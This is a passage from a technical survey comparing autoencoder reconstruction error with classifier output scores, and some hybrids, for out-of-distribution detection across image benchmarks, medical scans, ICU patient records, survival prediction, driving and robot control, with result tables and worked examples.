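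The comparison used MNIST and FashionMNIST as ID data, with four classifier architectures each trained five times on each dataset. The next table gives the average AUROC for a variational autoencoder, the MSP and a feature-based detector, which uses the Mahalanobis distance between an image's hidden features and those of training images in the predicted class.

| Images to detect | Autoencoder, MNIST | MSP, MNIST | Features, MNIST | Autoencoder, Fashion | MSP, Fashion | Features, Fashion |
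|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Adversarial | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Corrupted | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Invalid | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The MSP was far better at finding ambiguous images, while the autoencoder did better on adversarial and corrupted ones. On invalid images, which did better depended on the dataset. Other softmax scores gave almost the same results as the MSP. Entropy, for example, was within 0.01 of it in all eight tests.

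These averages don't show whether the classifier's design affects the ranking. Weiss and colleagues also list results for each of the four designs, but the mean AUROCs are identical in every list. That is hard to believe, because one design classified only 91% of ordinary digits correctly, while the other three classified 99% correctly. The lists probably repeat the overall averages by mistake.

### Why missing ambiguous images is not a fault

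Ambiguous images are rare in standard test sets. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images (out of 10,000) on which a classifier's predictions had the highest entropy, and judged only 18 possibly ambiguous. Most of the others were either invalid or clear digits that were hard for the classifier.

They therefore used a type of autoencoder to generate ambiguous images that combine features of two classes, such as one containing both a 0 and a 7. They also added such images to the training data, which made the ambiguous test images ID. An OOD detector should not give these images higher scores than other ID images, so the ideal AUROC is about 0.5. The autoencoder's AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.53 are close to that.

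The MSP's 0.96 is excellent for a system meant to warn of doubtful labels, but the same behavior would cause false alarms in an OOD detector. If 5% of ID images are ambiguous and all have lower MSPs than the rest, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images would reject exactly the ambiguous ones. It would also accept any OOD image with a higher MSP than the ambiguous images. This problem would not show up on a standard benchmark with hardly any ambiguous images.

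Adding ambiguous images to the training data also made the classifiers less confident and more accurate on such images. Their average entropy on ambiguous digits was 1.22, compared with 0.73 for classifiers trained only on ordinary digits. The correct label was among their top two choices for 98% of the ambiguous digits, compared with 64% for the classifiers trained only on ordinary digits. The MSP's AUROC of 0.96 therefore applies to classifiers trained with ambiguous images, and it might be lower for those trained without them.

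The autoencoder's result also needs some caution, because the ambiguous images came from another autoencoder and may have been smoother than real ones, and so easier to reconstruct. Many of the clothing images are also unrealistic, since few real objects could be either a shoe or a bag.

In theory, ambiguity in an image should not increase disagreement within an ensemble. Weiss and colleagues measured disagreement among 20 classifiers and found an AUROC of 0.57 on ambiguous clothing images, close to the ideal of 0.5. The AUROC was 0.84 on ambiguous digits, so the classifiers were not all unsure about the digits in the same way.

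These cases call for different responses. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If a scan shows an implant that was rare in the training data, the system should ask a human expert. If the scan is familiar but doesn't contain enough information for a diagnosis, reporting a probability could help the patient decide whether to have more tests. If the image isn't an ultrasound scan, the system should refuse to make a prediction. The MSP could be low in all three cases, so a low value isn't enough to determine which response is right.

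### Swapping digits and clothing

The autoencoder trained on digits detected clothing almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but the one trained on clothing did no better than chance at detecting digits, with an AUROC of 0.49. Weiss and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder trained on complex images also learns to reconstruct simpler ones accurately.

The swap affected the MSP much less, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.73. Weiss and colleagues attribute the MSP's moderate results to feature collapse. The autoencoder was ahead by 0.21 with digits as ID, and the MSP was ahead by 0.24 with clothing as ID, so testing only one direction would have made one method look clearly better. Averaged over both directions, the two methods were almost level, at 0.745 for the autoencoder and 0.76 for the MSP.

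Yong and colleagues' squared-error autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.98 on the same pair, with clothing as ID and digits as OOD, compared with 0.49 for the other autoencoder. Since one reconstruction detector can beat the MSP on this pair while another loses to it, a single autoencoder's result is weak evidence about the whole family.

### Deliberately deceptive images

Weiss and colleagues used four standard attacks to create their adversarial images. The autoencoder detected these images better than the MSP did, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.80 against 0.79 and 0.61. Because the attacks targeted only the classifier, these results do not show that the autoencoder would resist an attack designed to deceive it.

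The MSP may also do worse against a determined attacker than it did in these tests. An attack that makes only the smallest change needed to alter the label tends to produce a low MSP, so the detector flags the image. Weiss and colleagues point out that a stronger attack could make the classifier assign a probability close to 1 to the wrong label, and the MSP would then fail to reveal the attack.

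They accept that an attacker could also target an autoencoder or a feature-based detector, but consider this much harder. They did not test that claim in their experiments. Bouman and Heskes give some reason to doubt it, since they found unfamiliar images that an autoencoder reconstructed with far lower error than any of its training images.

To defeat the whole system, an attacker has to mislead the classifier and keep the OOD score below the threshold. A test of resistance would have to measure how often an attacker who knows about the detector can do both. It would also have to attack both families equally hard, or the detector attacked less thoroughly would seem safer.

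Shafaei and colleagues left adversarial images out of OD-test. They argue that whether an image is OOD doesn't depend on the model, whereas an adversarial image exploits the weaknesses of particular models.

### Which tests count

On corrupted images, the autoencoder's AUROC was 0.06 higher than the MSP's with both datasets. This is an advantage only if the operator wants an alarm for covariate shift. Weiss and colleagues say their detectors are meant to catch inputs that a classifier is likely to mislabel, but they calculated AUROC by counting every corrupted image as one to detect, even those the classifier labels correctly. A detector that ignored harmless corruption would score lower on this test, although it might be more useful.

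The choice of images can reverse the overall ranking. The next table averages the AUROCs above over both ID datasets, giving each test equal weight.

| Tests included | Autoencoder | MSP | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.750 | 0.785 | 0.758 |
| All except ambiguous images | 0.808 | 0.735 | 0.905 |
| Invalid images only | 0.745 | 0.760 | 0.965 |

The first row applies to an operator who wants a warning about any doubtful input, and the MSP beats the autoencoder there. If the goal is to detect any departure from the training distribution, the second row applies, and the autoencoder does better. The two are nearly equal in the third row, which covers the case where only new classes matter. The feature-based detector beats both in the last two rows, so an engineer who can read the classifier's hidden layers may not need to choose between the two families.

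All of these results come from small greyscale images. Weiss and colleagues chose simple datasets to keep the causes of failure separate, and they acknowledge that the findings may not hold for more complex ones.

### Newer tests on photographs

The 2026 comparison by Javid and colleagues uses colour photographs and much stronger reconstruction methods. Its main results cover only detectors that work without labels, so they don't include the MSP or energy. They do show that the choice of OOD images can change the ranking even within the reconstruction family. These are the AUROCs of the two diffusion methods from 2023:

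| ID data | OOD data | Noise and restore | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.944 | 0.821 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.642 | 0.834 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.870 | 0.748 |
| CIFAR-100 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.595 |

The noise method was better at detecting house numbers and inpainting was better at detecting faces, whichever CIFAR dataset was in-distribution. The noise method did better on nine of the 12 dataset pairs. A researcher who tested only on faces could have concluded that inpainting was better overall.

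Shared benchmarks can limit this freedom by fixing the datasets in advance. Yang, Wang and colleagues created OpenOOD because the lack of a common benchmark often led to unfair comparisons. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, present an expanded version with a public leaderboard. But a leaderboard ranks only the detectors that researchers have run on it, so ranking high among classifier-based scores is no evidence that a detector would beat an autoencoder or a diffusion model.

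Results from separate studies allow a rough comparison of the two families on CIFAR-10. With the ordinary classifier that Hein and colleagues tested in 2018, the MSP had an AUROC of about 0.85 on both house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs. The noise method and DUO both did better on house numbers, but on CIFAR-100 the noise method did much worse and DUO did slightly better.

This is weaker evidence than a direct test, because the studies used different samples of images and the classifier was a 2018 design with no extra pretraining. The pattern is still plausible. House numbers look quite unlike CIFAR-10 photographs, so a model that restores images can use many visible differences. CIFAR-100 photographs look similar to those in CIFAR-10 and differ mainly in what they show, and a classifier trained with labels is more likely to have learned features that capture that difference.

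## Which family does better in medicine, driving and robot control?

On hospital records, autoencoders detected corrupted values and patients from other hospitals much better than most measures of classifier uncertainty did. On medical scans, detectors that use a classifier's hidden features beat both families. Two recent tests of robot control compare reconstruction with other kinds of detector, but not with scores computed from the controller's outputs.

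### Medical scans

In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) sorted the reasons a chest X-ray classifier can receive an unsuitable image into three groups and tested detectors on each.

| OOD images | Examples for a classifier of frontal chest X-rays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the task | Handwritten digits, photographs, X-rays of hands | Many methods did adequately |
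| Wrongly prepared | Chest X-rays taken from the side, X-rays of children | Many methods did adequately |
| Unseen diseases | Enlarged hearts, collapsed lungs, masses, nodules | No method clearly beat guessing |

The tests were repeated on side-view chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and microscope slides of lymph nodes, although no unseen disease was available for the slides. Every method also failed on unseen diseases in the side-view X-rays.

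The reconstruction methods included ordinary and variational autoencoders, and the output methods included the MSP and ODIN. Cao and colleagues tuned each detector on some OOD datasets and tested it on others, as in OD-test.

The most accurate method on average was a simple two-class classifier trained to separate the hidden features of ID images from those of sample OOD images. Cao and colleagues group it with the MSP under "classifier-only methods", and report that the top three in this group beat every autoencoder except on retinal photographs. The two methods they name as best, the two-class classifier and the Mahalanobis distance, both use hidden features, so this result does not show that output scores work better than reconstruction. The two-class classifier also needs OOD examples for training, and Cao and colleagues suspect that it did well on unrelated images because they trained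 it on three OOD datasets instead of one.

Cao and colleagues describe their ranking as almost the opposite of the one Shafaei and colleagues found on ordinary images, although both groups used the same code for the methods they shared. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the data and tasks. Their set-up also put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. The classifier started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while the autoencoders started from scratch and received images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which could make a small nodule disappear. Most of the autoencoders also compressed each image to 512 numbers, far more than the four that worked best for chest X-rays in later tests by Cai and colleagues.

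The failure on unseen diseases matches the image benchmarks, where near-OOD inputs were also the hardest to detect. When Cao and colleagues plotted the autoencoder's codes, unrelated and wrongly prepared images formed separate groups, but X-rays of unseen diseases were mixed in with the ID ones. Detecting an unseen disease is harder than telling healthy scans from abnormal ones because the ID X-rays already included ten other conditions. An autoencoder trained on these X-rays has learned to reconstruct diseased lungs, and classifier training doesn't require learning what distinguishes an eleventh condition.

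### Patient records

In *Trust Issues* (2020), Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà studied networks that predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. Each record summarises the first 48 hours of care. It gives six statistics for each of 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH, over each of seven periods, or 588 numbers in all.

Every patient either dies in hospital or does not, so new classes are very unlikely here. OOD therefore means a covariate shift, such as a corrupted value, a new group of patients or a different hospital. Ulmer and colleagues compared an autoencoder and probabilistic PCA, which assigns each record a probability density, with several measures of classifier uncertainty, including the MSP and disagreement within ensembles.

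One test imitated corrupted data by multiplying one feature at a time by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. For most classifiers, the AUROC fell to well below 0.5 as the factor grew, when it should have risen. The classifiers became more confident as the inputs moved further from the training data, which ReLU networks tend to do. The autoencoder and probabilistic PCA did not have this problem.

The two-sensor example shows why. If a fault turns the readings (0.5, 0.5) into (0.5, 50), PCA rebuilds both as 25.25, and the MSE is about 613. The error is large because the two readings no longer agree. Many such disagreements can arise in the records, because the average, minimum and maximum heart rate are separate features and Ulmer and colleagues changed only one feature at a time. A real unit error would usually change all three together, which might be harder to detect with an autoencoder.

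Two of the more elaborate classifiers also coped with corrupted values. One, a network with a probability distribution for each weight, predicted death poorly, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63, compared with about 0.84 for the others. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its uncertainty came from failing to fit the training data. The other, an ensemble trained to keep its members different from one another, predicted death almost as well as the rest. Neither was reliable in the other tests.

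The second test left a group of patients out of training and treated them as OOD. The groups included women, men, patients with epilepsy, and emergency admissions. No method reliably detected any group except newborns, whose records differed the most from the rest. The autoencoder and probabilistic PCA failed less badly than the classifiers. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the patients in these groups are scattered among the others, even when many of their features differ on average.

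Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, extended the comparison to 24 detectors and newer versions of the two databases. eICU covers many American hospitals, and MIMIC-IV is less varied. These are the autoencoder's results:

| ID patients | OOD patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV patients | 0.965 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU patients | 0.998 |
| MIMIC-IV, first treated in the cardiovascular unit | First treated in other units | 0.794 |
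| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | Younger patients | 0.568 |
| eICU, Caucasian | Other ethnic groups | 0.551 |
| eICU, over 70 | Younger patients | 0.500 |

The first two rows show that swapping these databases made little difference, whereas swapping photographs and house numbers in the image tests reversed the autoencoder's results. One likely reason is that neither set of records is much simpler than the other. Probabilistic PCA, a simpler model, did at least as well as the autoencoder in all three eICU tests, while a VAE adapted to records with mixed types of data scored only 0.567 on patients from the other database.

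Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that the MSP did worse than guessing when they computed it from two older kinds of network, with MIMIC-IV as ID and eICU as OOD. With a transformer, it did better than guessing on both databases. The Mahalanobis distance between hidden features did best among the detectors attached to a classifier, and on one network it slightly outperformed the autoencoder and the density models on average. As with the medical scans, the classifier's hidden features contained useful information that its output probabilities did not show.

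### Survival prediction

Later medical benchmarks, including the large *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), have mostly kept to classification. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tested output scores on networks that predict how long cancer patients will survive or stay free of relapse. It used CT scans of 2,366 people with head and neck cancer. The OOD scans were taken with different scanner settings, such as a longer exposure or thicker slices. The patients had the same kind of disease, so this is another covariate shift.

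These networks divide the future into eight intervals and have a logit for an event, such as death, in each one. A further logit, fixed at zero, stands for no event in any interval. Since e⁰ = 1, softmax gives

P(no event) = 1 / (1 + e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₈))

The energy score is minus the log of the same denominator, so if it includes the fixed logit,

E = log P(no event)

The energy here measures only the patient's predicted chances. A high energy means that the network predicts a good outcome, although high energy is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar input. The table illustrates this with invented logits and three intervals.

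| Scan | Logits | P(no event) | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | −4, −3, −2, 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | −0.19 |
| OOD | −2, −1.5, −1, 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.55 |

Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in real scans. Most patients survive the early intervals, so training pushes the logits for those intervals well below zero. On scans with unfamiliar settings, the network tended to predict a higher risk, with logits closer to zero. That lowered the energy of the OOD scans and made them look more familiar than the ID ones.

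In the example, the MSP and the energy fall together, but a low MSP suggests that a scan is out-of-distribution, whereas a low energy suggests that it is in-distribution. The two scores therefore rank the scans in opposite orders, and the MSP's order is correct. The rankings are exactly opposite whenever "no event" is the most likely outcome for every patient. Some real patients have a poor outlook, so in practice the rankings are less strictly opposed.

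Zhao and colleagues trained 16 networks, one for each combination of four outcomes and four scanner settings, and tested each on 100 ID and 100 OOD scans. Averaged over the scanner settings, the AUROCs were:

| Predicted outcome | Energy | MSP | HazardDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.414 | 0.497 | 0.587 |
| Return of the cancer in the same place | 0.418 | 0.506 | 0.585 |
| Return in the same region | 0.453 | 0.524 | 0.569 |
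| Spread to distant parts of the body | 0.445 | 0.548 | 0.560 |

HazardDev is the paper's own score. For each time interval, it takes the patient's predicted probability of an event, given that none has happened yet, and subtracts the average for the training patients. It then adds up these differences across intervals. The differences keep their signs, so the score is high for patients with unusually high predicted risk and low for those with unusually low predicted risk.

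HazardDev outperforms energy almost entirely because its score has the right sign. Reversing the sign of the energy would give AUROCs of about 0.59, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.56, close to HazardDev's. Both scores would then flag high predicted risk, and neither could distinguish a scan with unfamiliar settings from an ordinary scan of someone with advanced cancer. Zhao and colleagues did not test an autoencoder, so their results show a weakness of output scores but not that reconstruction would do better.

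### Driving

Safety engineers call the conditions in which a vehicle must work safely its operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to explain how this differs from the training distribution. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car designed for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. A detector fitted to the training images might flag both signs, although the manufacturer has promised only that the car will handle the European one.

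A car also acts continuously, and its steering determines what its camera sees next. It can pass an unusual billboard without harm, or drift out of its lane through a series of small errors on an ordinary road. A safety driver needs to know whether the car is about to leave the road or hit something. To test whether a detector can predict this, each stretch of driving has to be labelled by what happened afterwards. An alarm on a snowy road that the car handles well then counts as a false alarm, even if the training data contained no snow. Timing also matters, since at 15 metres per second a warning two seconds before a collision leaves only 30 metres.

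Pomerleau's early test came close to this target because he compared reconstruction error with steering error. But an autoencoder that only rebuilds images has no information about steering, so the two errors are linked only if the unfamiliar parts of the image also cause the driver network's steering errors.

For output-based detection, an engineer can train several steering networks and measure how much their angles differ. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) point out in *InFeR* that such ensembles often need too much computing power for a moving robot. They also cite earlier work in which autoencoders, which learn from images but not from the actions taken, raised too many alarms.

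### Robots that follow paths

Wang and colleagues studied robots that learn to follow paths by imitating human operators. Their test set had 180 ten-second recordings. Half were normal, and in the other half something went wrong at the eighth second: the camera image went black, an obstacle blocked the path, or a person or object suddenly appeared nearby. Many of the recordings came from offices and gardens unlike those in the training data, so a detector that reacted to any new scenery would raise false alarms.

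The reconstruction detectors struggled with blocked paths that had few visual features. A plain surface close to the camera is easy to reconstruct, but the robot can't drive through it, so the simplicity problem could cause a collision here. The VAE also produced false alarms because its reconstruction error was high wherever the image had fine detail, whether or not the detail affected the robot's route.

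Wang and colleagues then kept the same trained VAE and changed only the score. Instead of the reconstruction error, they measured how far the distribution of the input's code was from the standard bell curve that training favours. For each number in the code, this divergence is

½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from the encoder. It is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and rises to 4.5 when μ = 3. This score detected failures better than the reconstruction error did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the code discards much of the irrelevant detail that makes reconstructed images noisy.

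Their own system, InFeR, uses the same score but takes the code from inside the control network. Training pushes the code to predict the operator's actions and discard other information. The better of two versions outperformed all the other detectors. In one image, it correctly highlighted a closed door as the obstacle, while the VAE highlighted the texture of the floor. Its mistakes included reacting too early to chairs and tables. In live trials, it detected all 40 blocked paths and 18 of 20 sudden obstacles.

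InFeR is closer to a feature-based detector than to either family, because it uses a hidden layer. None of the methods it was compared with used the uncertainty of the robot's chosen action, so the experiment is better evidence about how to compute an out-of-distribution score from a VAE than about whether reconstruction-based or output-based detection works better.

### A simulated lunar lander

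*OOD-RL-Bench* tests eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft trained to land. Nine kinds of fault begin a third of the way through a flight. These are four of the average AUROCs:

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Error in predicting the next state from the current state and action | 0.874 |
| Time-series features | Unusual patterns over a short period | 0.839 |
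| Ensemble | Disagreement between several predictions | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.705 |

The gap between the ensemble and the autoencoder is small, and it isn't a comparison of the two families, because the ensemble predicts how the spacecraft will move and the disagreement among its members doesn't measure how sure the controller is of its next action. The autoencoder did not come first on any of the nine faults.

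Detectors that use time or actions have an advantage when every individual reading looks normal. One fault replaces the current readings with slightly older ones, so each state is still familiar. Even the best detector on this fault, the dynamics model, scored only 0.697. The model was also slow to raise an alarm, taking an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334, compared with 130 for the autoencoder. Its alarm threshold was the highest score on any held-out normal transition, and many faults exceeded that threshold late or never.

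A detector can also look better than it is if its scores rise over time even without a fault. One method had an average AUROC of 0.901 when the benchmark compared scores after the fault with scores before it, but only 0.539 when it compared them with scores from the same moments of a normal flight. The method's scores rise during any landing, with or without a fault. Driving tests can have the same problem if every failure comes near the end of a recording. All of the benchmark's results come from one simulated task and one trained controller.

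### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

For five of the nine faults, the benchmark alters the recorded readings after the flight. The controller never receives the altered readings, so they can't have caused a crash, yet a detector must flag them to score well. This is a fair test of whether a detector recognises OOD inputs, but it provides no evidence about whether the detector can predict failure.

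The hospital records show how much these two goals can differ. The two databases hardly overlapped when Ulmer and colleagues plotted them together, and the autoencoder and probabilistic PCA were the best at telling them apart. But networks trained on one database predicted deaths well in the other. Suppose a network is wrong about 10% of patients at both its own hospital and a new one, and that it sees 900 patients from the first and 100 from the second. A perfect OOD detector would flag the 100 new patients and catch 10 of the 100 errors, the same number that flagging 100 patients at random would catch on average.

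CURE-OOD offers a more direct comparison, because Zhao and colleagues measured both detection and the loss of accuracy. They used the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients whose order of events the network predicts correctly. Two of the 16 combinations show the mismatch:

| Outcome and scanner setting | C-index, ID scans | C-index, OOD scans | HazardDev AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, exposure time | 0.725 | 0.686 | 0.624 |
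| Return in the same region, slice thickness | 0.741 | 0.577 | 0.523 |

The second shift did about four times as much damage but was barely detectable. Across all 16 combinations, the correlation between HazardDev's AUROC and the loss of accuracy was only 0.26, and it fell to 0.05 when Zhao and colleagues compared ranks instead of values. With 100 scans on each side, chance could easily move a single AUROC by 0.04. That noise would weaken the measured correlation, but a strong relationship should still have been visible.

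An operator who wants to catch wrong predictions may therefore have reason to prefer an output score even where it detects OOD inputs poorly. For example, the MSP did far better than the autoencoder on the ambiguous images of Weiss and colleagues, but it misses errors that the network makes with high confidence.

In Ulmer and colleagues' tests, the methods were barely better than guessing at recognising emergency admissions as OOD. The AUROC for predicting these patients' deaths was only 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.84 for patients in general. Part of the drop may arise because emergency patients resemble one another more closely and so are harder to rank. Ulmer and colleagues warn that hospital staff might treat several such patients before anyone noticed that the predictions had become unreliable.

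## Does combining the two families help?

A hybrid detector combines scores from more than one source. It can catch OOD inputs that one score misses, but only if the scores fail on different inputs.

Suppose an engineer trains an autoencoder and a classifier on handwritten digits. The table gives invented OOD scores for four inputs, in standard deviations above the average ID score. Each detector flags inputs that score above 1.64, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs if their scores are normally distributed.

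| Input | Reconstruction error | −MSP | Which score raises an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image (OOD) | −2 | 4 | MSP only |
| Digit that could be a 4 or a 9 (ID) | 0 | 3 | MSP only, a false alarm |
| Letter B, an unseen class (OOD) | 0.5 | 0 | Neither |
| Random noise (OOD) | 8 | −0.5 | Reconstruction only |

A hybrid could catch both the blank image, which is easy to reconstruct but matches no digit, and the noise, which gets a confident label but is hard to reconstruct. It would still miss the B, which has familiar strokes and looks like an 8, and it could still raise a false alarm on the ambiguous digit. Weiss and colleagues found a similar split on real images, where the MSP was better at finding ambiguous digits and an autoencoder was better at finding corrupted ones.

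### When a second score does harm

Adding a weak score to a good one can make detection worse. Suppose a good score is 3 standard deviations higher on average for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, with the same spread for both. The next table shows the effect of adding a second, independent score with equal weight.

| Separation of the second score | AUROC | OOD inputs missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
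| No second score | 0.983 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.977 | 12% |
| 0 (guessing) | 0.933 | 32% |
| −1 (wrong way round) | 0.841 | 59% |

A score with a separation of 1 is informative, with an AUROC of 0.76 by itself, but adding it to the good score gives a worse result than the good score alone. The second score adds as much random variation as the first but less separation. If the separations are d₁ and d₂, adding the second score changes the AUROC from Φ(d₁/√2) to Φ((d₁ + d₂)/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The sum is better only if d₂ is more than about 0.41 times d₁. If the two scores tend to rise and fall together, the second needs an even larger separation.

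The last row shows a realistic risk with pixel autoencoders, which often reconstruct simple OOD images better than ID ones. A smaller weight on the reconstruction score would limit the damage, but the best weight depends on how well each score separates ID inputs from OOD inputs the engineer has not yet seen.

### Ways to join two scores

Energy and reconstruction error have different units, so an engineer has to put them on one scale before combining them. The usual method is to subtract each score's average on held-out ID inputs and divide by its standard deviation, as in the first table. This requires no OOD examples.

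The simplest rule is then a weighted sum, like the one that added latent distance to reconstruction error in 2018. With equal weights and independent scores, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 2.33. The rule flags the noise, which scores 7.5, and the ambiguous digit, which scores 3. But it misses the blank image, which scores only 2 because its low reconstruction error cancels half of the MSP's contribution to the sum.

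An either-alarm rule avoids this by rejecting an input if at least one score is above its own threshold, but it can raise more false alarms. If each detector flags 5% of ID inputs, the pair flags 5% if they flag the same inputs and 10% if none overlap. Setting each rate to 2.5% keeps the combined rate at or below 5%, but each detector then misses more OOD inputs. In the earlier example, pairing the good score with a useless one under this rule would raise the share of OOD inputs missed from 9% to about 15%, less than half the share that the sum would miss.

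A trained combiner learns the weights from examples. Logistic regression, a common choice, turns two scores into a probability:

P(OOD) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b))

Training fits w₁, w₂ and b to labelled ID and OOD examples. If the only OOD examples are random noise, the combiner may rely entirely on reconstruction error and then miss blank images.

*Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion* (2025) combines detectors of fake speech. The combiner has little to learn unless its training examples include some that the individual detectors get wrong. The choice of examples is critical for performance in new conditions, so the study also tries simply adding the detectors' calibrated scores.

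### Adding a decoder to the classifier

The abnormality module, a reconstruction method that Hendrycks and Gimpel presented in 2016, is trained to combine signals from both families. They froze the classifier and its decoder, then trained extra layers to tell clean examples from corrupted ones using both the squared reconstruction errors and the softmax probabilities.

For handwritten digits, the corrupted examples were blurred, rotated or noisy. The module raised the average AUROC over five OOD datasets from 0.93 with the MSP to 1.00 (rounded). AUROC on printed characters, which were not among the corruptions, rose from 0.87 to 1.00. In the speech tests, the module helped most with the background noises that the MSP detected worst. AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.95 for restaurant noise, from 0.70 to 0.98 for car noise and from 0.75 to 1.00 for airport noise. It rose less for Chinese speech, from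 0.79 to 0.90.

These gains are large, but Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test the module without its decoder, or reconstruction error without the module, so it is unclear how much the combination contributed. Digits are also favourable ID data for reconstruction.

### Comparing reconstructions in feature space

Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *READ*, kept the autoencoder separate from the classifier but measured its errors with the classifier's hidden features. Their detector reconstructs an image x as x̂, runs both through the classifier and compares the resulting features, f(x) and f(x̂). A change in the background that barely affects the features then adds little to the error. In the version for an already trained classifier, READ-MD, the OOD score is

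s(x) = M(f(x), nearest class average) + λ × M(f(x), f(x̂))

where M is the squared Mahalanobis distance. READ therefore combines reconstruction with a feature-based score rather than an output score.

The weight λ is meant to correct for simple images. A lossless compression program measures each image's complexity by how far it can shrink the file. If the result is within the normal range for training images, λ is 0.5; otherwise it is 1. In the earlier invented example, an autoencoder trained on photographs had an error of 10 on photographs and 7 on house numbers. Halving the error for images of normal complexity lowers the photographs' error to 5, so the house numbers correctly have the higher error. However, the normal range excludes the simplest and most complex 5% of training images, so some ID images also keep their full error and become more likely to cause false alarms.

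Jiang and colleagues measured each part with CIFAR-10 as ID, averaging over nine OOD datasets:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest class | 46.3% | 0.902 |
| Reconstruction error in feature space | 55.3% | 0.754 |
| Sum of the two | 37.6% | 0.908 |
| Sum with the complexity weight | 33.3% | 0.923 |
| The same, with ODIN's change to the image | 28.5% | 0.934 |

Combining the scores clearly reduced FPR95 but hardly changed AUROC. However, the plain sum was only slightly better than the classifier's energy score, which had an FPR95 of 38.3% without an autoencoder. Most of READ-MD's lead over energy comes from the complexity weight and the change to the image. Jiang and colleagues chose the detector's settings using noise and corrupted ID images rather than the test datasets.

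The average also hides losses on some datasets. These are FPR95s with CIFAR-10 as ID:

| OOD images | Energy | Mahalanobis | READ-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resized scenes (LSUN) | 27.9% | 34.1% | 9.4% |
| Textures | 52.5% | 18.0% | 10.3% |
| House numbers | 35.4% | 15.3% | 12.0% |
| Places | 40.9% | 74.2% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.5% | 71.8% | 76.5% |

On CIFAR-100, whose images closely resemble those in CIFAR-10, READ-MD accepts about 50% more OOD images than energy does. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder reconstructs such images about as well as ID ones, so the reconstruction term adds variation without separating the two. With the datasets swapped, READ-MD's FPR95 was 95.0%, no better than guessing, compared with 81.8% for the MSP.

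Jiang and colleagues also built READ-ED, a version that retrains the classifier. Its distance score alone had an FPR95 of 13.7% and its reconstruction score alone had 78.7%, but adding the two scores lowered the FPR95 to 12.4%. A score that is weak on average can still help if it detects inputs that the stronger one misses.

### Reconstructing features with PCA

Other hybrids apply PCA to the classifier's features, so they need no second neural network. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, first asked why the reconstruction error of these features fails as an OOD score. If h is the feature vector and μ its average over training inputs, the error is

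e = ‖h − μ‖ × sin θ

where θ is the angle between h − μ and the surface that PCA keeps. OOD inputs tended to have larger angles, as expected, but they also had shorter vectors, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

Guan and colleagues therefore divide the error by the length of h, much as Zhou did when reconstructing features. They call the result r and multiply the energy E by 1 − r:

s(x) = (1 − r) × E

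Suppose an ID input has an energy of −12 and an r of 0.34, while an OOD input has an energy of −10 and an r of 0.57. Their combined scores are −7.9 and −4.3, so the gap grows from 2 to 3.6. Multiplying avoids having to choose a weight, but it works as intended only when the energy is negative. If the energy is positive, a larger reconstruction error lowers the score and makes the input look more familiar.

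The next table shows the average FPR95 before and after Guan and colleagues added the PCA error to four existing scores. BATS, like ReAct, limits unusual feature values before calculating the energy.

| Original score | ImageNet as ID, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 as ID, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.0% → 62.7% | 39.7% → 36.1% |
| Energy | 58.4% → 49.5% | 24.7% → 25.2% |
| BATS | 44.0% → 33.2% | 28.6% → 29.5% |
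| ReAct | 31.4% → 18.7% | 25.9% → 27.5% |

Adding the reconstruction error improved every score on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it slightly raised FPR95 for three of the four scores, even though their AUROCs improved. The gains on ImageNet also varied across out-of-distribution datasets. For the energy score, FPR95 fell from 53.7% to 29.3% on textures but only from 64.9% to 64.1% on Places.

ViM, short for "virtual-logit matching", adds the two kinds of evidence instead of multiplying them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, also start with the part of the feature vector that lies off the main PCA surface. They multiply its length, R, by a constant α and treat the result as the logit of an extra "OOD" class. The detector's score is the softmax probability of that class:

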